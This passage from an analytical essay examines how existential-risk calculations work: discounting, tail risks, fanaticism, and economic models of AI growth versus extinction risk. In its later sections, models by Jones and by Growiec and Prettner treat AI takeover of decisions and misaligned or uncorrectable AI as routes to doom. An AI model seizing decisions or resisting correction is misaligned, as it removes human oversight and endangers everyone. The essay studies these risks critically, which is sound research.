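If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it secures this century, worth v, and everything afterwards, worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

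fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out. At r = 20%, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of securing five centuries, so it is worth a tenth of a century. At r = 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of securing fifty centuries, so it is still worth a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth just one century.

At today's population, a tenth of a century is still about 80 billion years of human life. But no single donor can cut the risk by 10%. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers an action that cuts it by a trillionth. On this model, that is worth about ten months of one person's life, so helping several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

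Ord's formulas for the area under the curve give much larger answers because they take the length of the future as given. If the risk per century is constant, though, it would have to be below about one in two million for humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years.

The stakes would be larger if later centuries were better or more populous than this one. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. At r = 20%, Thorstad finds that a 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half a century. If value instead grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space, the same cut is worth about 60 centuries. With cubic growth and r = 0.2%, it is worth about 75 million centuries. Growth therefore adds most when risk is already low, so it gives less support to arguments that start from high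 risk. Assuming that today's efforts have lasting effects also adds little. With constant value and a 20% risk, a 10% cut in every century's risk is worth five-ninths of a century.

### If the danger is temporary

A better reply is that the danger may not last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those which survive this "time of perils" become fairly safe. To include this in the model, let the risk stay at r for N centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

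fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table applies the formula to a 10% cut when r is 20%, with the answers measured in centuries like this one.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
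|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the danger ends with this century and the risk then falls to 0.01%, the cut in risk is worth about 200 centuries, or 2,000 times what it would be worth if the risk stayed constant. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, the same as under constant risk, because humanity would have a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving that long.

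A later risk of 0.01% is a demanding assumption, because it about equals Ord's estimate of the risk per century from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It leaves almost no room for dangers that people create, which make up nearly all of the one-in-six existential risk Ord estimates for this century.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people looked after everybody, its reason to prevent extinction would be at most twenty times stronger, and the risk has to fall much further than that. Settling other planets protects against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

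The economic argument is stronger. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner showed in 2020 that this could eventually drive existential risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the dangers people fear most come from technology. The 2025 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner ties the danger to technology, so it largely avoids this problem. But Thorstad also objects that societies may not spend what they should, and that objection still applies. Safety benefits every country, so each would rather let the others pay for it.

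The drop in risk can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose you give a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 99% chance to constant risk. The 10% cut is then worth about 2.1 centuries on average, 21 times the constant-risk figure, and nearly all of that comes from the 1%. This is a good reply to the argument that the stakes are small because the drop is improbable. But anyone who counts unlikely good futures must also count unlikely bad ones, including those in which humanity survives but most lives are miserable.

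### Would advanced AI make the drop more likely?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) criticizes only the arguments for the drop in risk that do not appeal to AI. This is a large exception, since many people who expect the danger to end expect AI to end it. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Time of perils* lists reasons Carl Shulman gave in 2022 for thinking AI could do so. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

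The same machines could keep one constitution in force for millions of years. If lock-in is feasible, so is a very long period of low risk, but people might not want to live in it. The table assumes that each safe century is as good as this one. Under an AI-enforced dictatorship, a safe century could have much less value, or even negative value.

Thorstad has also argued that it is hard to justify assuming that risk will fall if it comes from technology that is advancing quickly. AI would speed up that advance, which could bring new weapons sooner but could also end the dangerous period sooner. With ten centuries at a 20% risk each, humanity has about an 11% chance of getting through. If AI squeezed the same dangers into one century, the chance would still be 11%, but cutting that century's risk by 10% would be worth about 890 centuries, compared with 27 for the same cut in one of the ten,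 because one generation would face all the danger. The cut would presumably be much harder to make when the risk is 89% than when it is 20%, though.

Advanced AI is probably the best reason to expect a drop. But it helps only if people can make AI systems reliably safe and stop anyone from building dangerous ones, and whether they can is the main uncertainty.

### Tarsney's model of later events

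The effects of a good action today might also disappear for reasons other than extinction. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) tests whether this defeats longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. The challenge is that the future is very large but also very hard to predict, especially further ahead.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years, which is where he starts the clock. The long-run value of that research is

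p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] e^(−rt) dt

- p is how much the grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for all that time, they could raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 in 100 trillion.
- E is the value of civilisation on Earth each year, which he sets at 6 billion years of healthy life.
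- S is the value per settled star each year, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have reached by time t. He assumes 300 million people per star and expansion at a tenth of light speed.
- r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the grant's effect. A later catastrophe would do this by destroying the civilisation that the grant had saved. So would the arrival of aliens, or the evolution of another intelligent species, if it filled the gap that human extinction would have left.

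The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by time t. The table shows what the research is worth if the health programmes are worth 1.

| Average time between cancelling events | If people settle space | If they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
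| 100 million years | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, the research does more good than the health programmes as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, the events have to be more than about 80 million years apart for the research to do more good. The thresholds differ so much because settled space grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴, so for much of the range, making the events ten times rarer makes the research 10,000 times more valuable.

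Thorstad's risk of 20% a century corresponds to an r of about 0.0022 a year. If that rate continued forever, Tarsney's research grant would be worth less than a thousandth of the health programmes, even with space settlement. But Tarsney deliberately chose a low figure for p, the grant's chance of saving civilisation. If p were one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support 100 times as much value as the Earth does today, the research would be worth more than the health programmes even without travel to other stars, as long as r was below 0.006 a year.

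No one knows r to within many powers of ten. Tarsney thinks it is below 0.01 a year and sees no clear reason to rule out one in a hundred billion billion. This uncertainty strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose there is an equal chance that cancelling events come once every thousand years or once every million. The average of the two rates is about one event every 2,000 years, and at that rate the research is worth roughly 0.5% as much as the health programmes. But if we average the research's values in the table instead of the rates, it is worth about 24 million times as much as the health programmes, because nearly all of that average comes from the million-year case. Uncertainty about r doesn't help in the constant-risk model, where a proportional cut in risk is worth fv whatever r is.

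The case for the research can therefore rest on plausible but unproven assumptions, chiefly that people will settle space and that their civilisation will be very stable. Someone who gives these assumptions only small probabilities can still reach the same conclusion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of settlement, and a further 1-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events are at least a million years apart, make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about this because the advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though on more optimistic views that probability would be more like one in 100 million. Whether anyone should act on such small probabilities is a question for decision theory.

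He also finds that the relevant future may be much shorter than billions of years. If cancelling events come every 100,000 years or so, 99% of the research's value arrives within about a million years.

### People who are never born

The calculations so far count every happy life that never happens as a loss. On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists can't be worse off. On these views, it is good to make people happier, but neither good nor bad to create additional happy people.

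On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is a much smaller loss. About eight billion people would die, losing perhaps 40 years each, but the 10¹⁶ people who might have lived on Earth over the next billion years would not count. The difference between Parfit's war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone would mainly be the last 80 million deaths. Bostrom's calculation about when to build superintelligence used a similarly narrow count.

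Parfit himself raised the standard objection, the non-identity problem. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nearly everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a government uses up the world's resources and leaves people in 2300 with hard lives that are still worth living. If it had been more careful, those particular people would never have been born. A strict person-affecting view implies that the government's choice was not worse for any of them, which most people find hard to believe.

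Some versions hold that creating a miserable person is bad even though creating a happy one isn't good. A permanent tyranny could then still be astronomically bad, while extinction would be bad only for the people it killed. Even so, those people might lose more than their remaining years, since extinction would end projects and traditions they hoped would outlast them.

Few people are certain of any theory about this. Tarsney notes that if someone weighs moral theories by their probability, a theory that counts all future lives may outweigh the rest even if they think it unlikely, because it assigns so much value to the future. That method is controversial, partly because it gives the most influence to whichever theory assigns the largest values.

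### Can anyone predictably make things better?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how many decisions depend on the far future. He accepts that some may. For example, in the 1990s the United States Congress began funding a search for dangerous asteroids. The search cost $70 million and has found about 95% of those more than a kilometre wide. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Suppose that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and that a warning would remove that chance.

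If 10¹³ people are still to come, those numbers work out to about $42,000 per life saved. Thorstad gives $7, which seems to leave out how rarely such asteroids hit. The best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so at that price the search looks worse than they do. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, the search costs about $42 per life saved and looks far better than the charities.

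For most other decisions, Thorstad expects the long-run effects to matter much less. Large effects usually fade. American bombing destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but both cities had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Effects that last are hard to classify as good or bad. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, and historians still don't know whether the world is better for it. When people know so little, the possible benefits and harms largely cancel out in the expected value. Thorstad adds that people can choose only among options they have thought of, so a use of their money that would transform the future is no help to them if they don't know about it.

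Thorstad's point about fading hardly applies to extinction, which is permanent unless something replaces humanity. The worry about cancelling is more serious for AI, because trying to make AI safer can make it more dangerous, whereas looking for asteroids doesn't attract them. His example is OpenAI, in which effective altruists invested at least $30 million in the hope of making the industry more careful. The money may instead have helped build a company that develops dangerous systems. He also suggests that lobbying for limits on chip exports may have worsened relations between the United States and China.

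If Thorstad is right about OpenAI, the investment made a catastrophe more likely, and a vast future makes that mistake worse. So the example isn't evidence that the stakes are small, but it does show that someone who multiplies a huge stake by a tiny change in probability needs to know whether the probability rises or falls.

### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill raises a different doubt about acting now, that future people may be able to do more. He argues against the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, where influence again means how much good direct spending can do.

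MacAskill starts with the chance you would give to being among the million most influential people if you knew nothing about your place in history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, that chance is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence that multiplied the odds by more than 10 million. A typical randomised trial with a just-significant result multiplies the odds by about three. The arguments that this century is special are informal, and MacAskill thinks it more likely that they contain a mistake than that people today live at such an extraordinary time.

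MacAskill's other argument is that if knowledge keeps improving, people in 2100 should be able to spend money better than we can. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. Even in 1970, nobody knew about nuclear winter and people could do little to make AI safer. But MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual, because everyone lives on one planet and the economy is growing much too fast for the growth to last. He concludes that the peak of influence could easily fall in the next few millennia, but not necessarily in our lifetimes.

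Mogensen replies that MacAskill's calculation assumes what is in doubt. It stipulates that trillions of people will follow, whereas people who call this the hinge of history mean that humanity might soon die out. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the right starting probability is the average of 1/N across the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people Mogensen counts as alive now are the last, that future alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. The evidence would still have to multiply the odds by about 8,500 to reach one in ten, but that requirement is demanding rather than absurd.

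Mogensen also points out that the upward trend in the value of spending doesn't show whether to spend now or save. If investing has become more useful at the same rate, the trend gives no reason to wait. And it is unclear what counts as investment, since a longtermist who spends money on AI safety today is already buying benefits in the far future.

Neither side of this dispute argues that the future is small. MacAskill's advice to save makes sense only if the future is long enough to reward patience and the money survives and remains useful. Someone who expects superintelligence within a decade or two would have little time to invest. In 2025, MacAskill himself estimated that events this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, which gives the present far more weight than a random position in history would. Even if this century matters that much, people may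 not know what to do about it.

### The objection from present harms

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to how these calculations affect politics. They write for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that investigates harms such as algorithmic discrimination and poor conditions for the workers who train AI. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter. But they think longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, present guesses as measurements, and make their priorities look neutral by choosing a harm everyone opposes.

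Critics argue that once someone multiplies a 1% chance by a nearly endless number of future lives, no violation of anyone's rights today can matter as much. Rights don't fit easily into such a calculation, because part of the point of a right is that benefits to others can't simply outweigh it. AI companies may also find it convenient to talk about extinction, since research on a distant catastrophe lets them look responsible, while rules about the harms they are causing now would cost them money.

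Many of the people most worried about superintelligence want governments to delay or ban it, so it is unfair to accuse them of treating it as inevitable. The complaint about false precision is better founded, because Tarsney's answer depends heavily on a number that nobody can estimate. But this kind of arithmetic doesn't always make the far future look more important. Thorstad used it to show that a cut in extinction risk might be worth only a fraction of the value of one century.

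Müller and Spielkamp also give examples of money going to long-term safety, including $336 million from the funder Open Philanthropy, but they don't show how much funding this took away from work on present harms. Some of that money might never have gone to such work. Their point about rights doesn't depend on how much was lost. Even if preventing extinction would do the most good, it takes a further argument to show that a government may neglect its duties to people alive now in order to prevent it.

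They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate, and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. If that is right, a longtermist has reasons to care about AlgorithmWatch's work beyond its effects this decade. Courts and journalists who can hold an AI company to account now would also make it harder for anyone to use AI to seize power later.

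## What happens to a risk calculation when the possible loss has no upper limit?

Suppose a technology has a 1/2 chance of causing a loss of 2 units (lives, dollars or anything else), a 1/4 chance of a loss of 4, a 1/8 chance of a loss of 8, and so on forever. There is a 3/4 chance that the loss will be 4 or less. But each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, and so on), so the expected loss is infinite. Mathematicians have puzzled since the eighteenth century over the St Petersburg game, a version with prizes instead of losses.

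A cap on losses makes the expected loss finite. If losses larger than 2ⁿ can't happen, only the first n possibilities remain and the expected loss is n. A cap of about a million (2²⁰) gives 20, and a cap of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) gives 40. Someone unsure which of these caps is right would still know the expected loss to within a factor of two.

This works only because larger losses become less likely fairly quickly. The table compares three rates.

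| How fast the probability falls | Cap of a million | Cap of a trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss twice as large is a quarter as likely | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A loss twice as large is half as likely | 20 | 40 | Infinite |
| A loss four times as large is half as likely | 2,046 | 2.1 million | Infinite |

The cap makes no practical difference in the top row. In the bottom row, a cap a million times higher makes the expected loss a thousand times larger, so nobody could estimate that loss without knowing the cap. The single worst possibility accounts for half of the expected loss.

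All three rows have fat tails, meaning that the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) suggests a practical test of whether a tail is fat enough to cause trouble. Suppose a planner is deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. The planner first calculates the distance ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats the calculation with cutoffs of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 years. The tail is manageable if the distance settles down, but if it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200 to 400 to 1,000, there is no best policy.

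### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change might fail this kind of test. He guessed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and climate scientists have since narrowed the range. But his main result, which became known as the dismal theorem, doesn't depend on them. It needs three assumptions:

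- An extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. Economists describe how fast with a number called relative risk aversion, θ (theta). If θ is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.
- Consumption two centuries from now could fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- People don't know how widely future consumption could vary, and have to estimate this from a limited amount of evidence.

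The third assumption makes extreme outcomes more likely. If people knew the spread of a bell curve exactly, an outcome ten standard deviations below average would have a chance of about one in 100 billion trillion. If they have estimated the spread from ten or so observations, the true spread might be much larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve called Student's t. With ten degrees of freedom, the same outcome has a chance of about one in 1.3 million.

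Weitzman then asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let y be the change in the logarithm of consumption, f(y) its probability density, and β a discount factor for time. The answer is

β × ∫ e^(−θy) f(y) dy

When consumption collapses, y is a large negative number and e^(−θy) grows exponentially. The t curve shrinks only as a power of y, too slowly to offset that growth, so the total is infinite. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but the total remains infinite for any finite amount of evidence.

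Weitzman avoided the conclusion that people should pay an infinite price by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a statistical life. If people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they value a statistical life at $10 million. The equivalent figure for civilisation is presumably enormous, and much of the result depends on which figure an analyst chooses. That puts climate policy near the bottom row of the table. It also led Weitzman to think that the tail could matter more than the discount rate, which economists had been arguing about for years.

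### Is the tail really that fat?

Nordhaus objected that the theorem assumes that zero consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting were one in 10 to the power of a million. He preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

He also argued that a limit on warming would remove the infinity, and used Antarctic ice cores to put that limit at about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already answered this objection: even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows how much damage 12°C would do, so the loss is still limited only by the value of civilisation.

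To measure how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of the observations. He described the tail with an exponent, k, where halving the remaining output makes an event 2ᵏ times rarer. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 for the worst disasters to 4.5. He concluded that if k is 3, expected values become infinite only if θ is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

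That threshold looks one too high. If k is 3, each further halving of output is eight times rarer. If θ is also 3, each halving makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable. Every halving then adds the same amount to the total, as in the middle row of the table, so the total grows without limit. Nordhaus seems to have put the exponent for cumulative probability into a formula that needs the exponent for probability density, which is smaller by one. With the lowest estimate of k, a θ of about 2.3 would be enough to make the total infinite, and economists do use values of 2 and 3. His data are therefore less reassuring than he thought. They also come from countries that could trade with the outside world while they recovered.

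Nordhaus is more convincing when he points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nobody could stop the very worst asteroids, they would add the same loss to every option, and a planner could ignore them however terrible they were. A decision depends on how much the options change the tail. He ends by listing other dangers that might have such tails, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

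Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular form. Those ideas still hold up fairly well, because a very large finite loss can dominate a calculation almost as much as an infinite one.

### When ruin can spread

Weitzman still wanted to weigh costs against benefits, with a very large number on one side. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors argued that nobody should do this for some risks. If an action might cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, the people proposing it must prove that it is safe, unless scientists are already nearly certain that it is. They consider ordinary risk analysis good enough for local harms, such as accidents at nuclear power stations. They put genetically modified crops in the spreading category, and a self-copying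 AI system that could cause harm across the planet would presumably belong there too.

They argue that averages mislead when you can't recover from a loss. A bet that ruins you 1% of the time and otherwise makes you 5% richer raises your expected wealth by almost 4% a round. After 500 rounds, players' average wealth is about 260 million times what it was at the start, but more than 99% of them are ruined and the few survivors hold all the money. Humanity is a single player, so it can't collect the average, and if it keeps taking even a small risk of ruin, it will eventually be ruined.

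That last step holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If the risk kept shrinking fast enough, humanity could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. The argument is therefore stronger against an industry that will keep releasing riskier systems than against a single release.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong precautionary rules forbid every option, including doing nothing. If advanced AI could prevent an engineered pandemic, refusing to build it also risks ruin. Taleb and his co-authors can answer that a suspicion needs a plausible mechanism, but people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible. One such disagreement concerns their own example, genetically modified crops. A large 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were worse for human health than conventional ones.

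If ruin is infinitely bad, a 1% chance of it is exactly as bad as a 50% chance, because both have an infinite expected loss. A rule that treats these chances as equal doesn't help someone trying to make AI safer. I think the principle works better for deciding who has to produce the evidence than for choosing between options that are all risky.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers have found that risk calculations can run into trouble even when the stakes are finite. In a version of an example from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), you have one year left to live, and somebody offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. That looks like a good trade. You can then keep swapping, and each swap looks as good as the first, because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts your chance of getting it by only another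 thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting anything is about one in 5 billion trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive consequences. On a *reckless* theory, you should make all the swaps. On a *timid* theory, you may refuse at some point, which means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. On the third kind of theory, each swap is an improvement but the last ticket is still no better than the first, so "better than" doesn't carry through a chain of comparisons.

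Maximising expected value without a cap on value is reckless, because a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss can decide the choice. Tarsney calls this "Pascalian fanaticism", after Pascal's argument for betting on God. The obvious remedy is to cap value, but that has a surprising drawback.

Suppose n trillion happy lives have a value of n/(n + 1), which can never exceed 1. You can save 1 trillion lives for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 3 trillion. If nobody else ever lives, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so you should not gamble. Now suppose you learn that 10 trillion happy aliens lived and died in a distant galaxy long ago. The certain option brings the total value to 0.917, while the gamble brings it to 0.919 on average, so you should gamble. Learning about the aliens changes what you should do, even though nothing you do can affect them.

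Hayden Wilkinson objects in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that if you reject fanaticism, your choice between two ways of helping people today may depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He concludes that accepting fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives.

But having no ceiling also leads to contradictions. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs (2021), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that people whose preferences generate the St Petersburg paradox violate natural extensions of the standard axioms of rational choice. For example, you and a friend might each hold a ticket for the St Petersburg game. With no ceiling, an unplayed ticket is worth more than any prize it can pay. So whatever your ticket pays, you would give up the winnings, plus a dollar, for your friend's unplayed ticket. Since you know this in advance, it seems you should agree to the swap before either of you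 plays, which means paying a dollar to exchange your ticket for an identical one.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms rule out unbounded utility. A defender of fanaticism can reasonably reply that principles which work for a finite list of outcomes may not work for an infinite one. But Wilkinson's case for fanaticism also relies on principles that look obvious in simple examples, so neither side can claim that its view merely follows common sense.

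### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The choice of ceiling has practical consequences for AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g, say 10%, but carries a probability δ, say 1%, of killing everyone. He calls his values for δ "completely made up".

After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones counts death as zero and lets survivors enjoy a yearly utility of u(c) forever. The best T is then the one that maximises

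e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of use reduces the chance of survival by a proportion δ. It raises utility by a proportion g × c × u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. Society should stop when these are equal, which happens when

u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should keep running the AI until the ratio reaches 10.

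How long that takes depends on the shape of utility. Consumption, c, is measured in multiples of today's level, so it starts at 1. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. This takes 40 years, and the chance that everyone dies in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

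If θ is 2 instead, utility is 7 − 1/c. It starts at 6 and can never reach 7, however rich people get. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so society should switch the AI off after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If θ is 3, it should switch the AI off after 2.4 years, having taken a 2% risk.

The three versions give the same answer about whether to start, because in each one a year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption. At that value, 10% growth justifies a yearly risk of at most 10/6, or about 1.7%. If the yearly risk δ is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. People on lower incomes could reasonably disagree. When θ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to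 4% for the same growth.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking to get AI instead of ordinary growth of 2% a year. He considers the possibilities that consumption becomes infinite and that AI halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%.

| Utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
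| Almost logarithmic (θ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| θ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| θ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. When θ is 2, infinite consumption raises yearly utility only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would gradually take them toward 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

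Longer lives matter so much because utility per year has a ceiling but the number of years doesn't. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more, enough on its own to justify a 25% risk.

The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

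### Why two similar models disagree

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, reach much stricter conclusions with the same kind of utility function. They break the danger into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that it starts out aligned but can't be corrected when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of doom is

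p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. The second term matters because a disaster might come long after the takeover. For example, an AI might pursue growth while its side effects build up, or stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

Growiec and Prettner then compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover with one that grows at up to 40% a year after one. They assume that very fast growth requires a takeover because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. In their main case, growth after a takeover is 30%, the discount rate is 3% and θ is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If a takeover made eventual extinction certain, the planner should accept a takeover only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with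 the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept a takeover. The tolerable immediate risk rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with θ at 2.

That last figure is several thousand times lower than Jones's result for the same θ, mostly because of the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the consumption level where people can barely survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. Bare survival would then cost the average American about a dollar a year, which is far too little. When θ is 2, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. If their comparison used Jones's figure of 6 instead, the tolerable risk would be about 8% when θ is 2 and about 16% when θ is 1.5.

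A ceiling on utility makes people cautious, but it doesn't by itself make them refuse nearly all risk. How cautious they should be also depends on how close they already are to the ceiling.

### What is it worth spending to make AI safer?

For someone who expects AI to arrive regardless, the decision is instead how much to spend on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4% of its output responding to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected.

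Jones's main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. He sets θ at 2 and puts no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount for the country to spend on safety is 15.8% of its output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% and is at least 1% in 65% of them. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending achieves too little. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the right figure is at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

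Jones's 15.8% figure doesn't seem to fit with his own value of life. With output of $85,000 per person a year, spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. That spending would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The reason appears to be that he measures spending as a share of a decade's output but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. After correcting for this, his main case justifies spending only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and spending 15.8% requires a risk of 10%.

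Jones's starting point is still useful. Spending 1% of output on safety for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. No one knows whether spending on that scale would achieve this much, and Jones's figures for its effectiveness are guesses.

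Growiec and Prettner ask what share of their consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger completely. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they would give up 87.5% to remove an immediate 10% risk. This figure is a poor guide to a safety budget because it assumes that the money is certain to work. It is also so large partly because people would be giving up a share of an income that grows 30% a year indefinitely.

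### Replacing infinity with a large number

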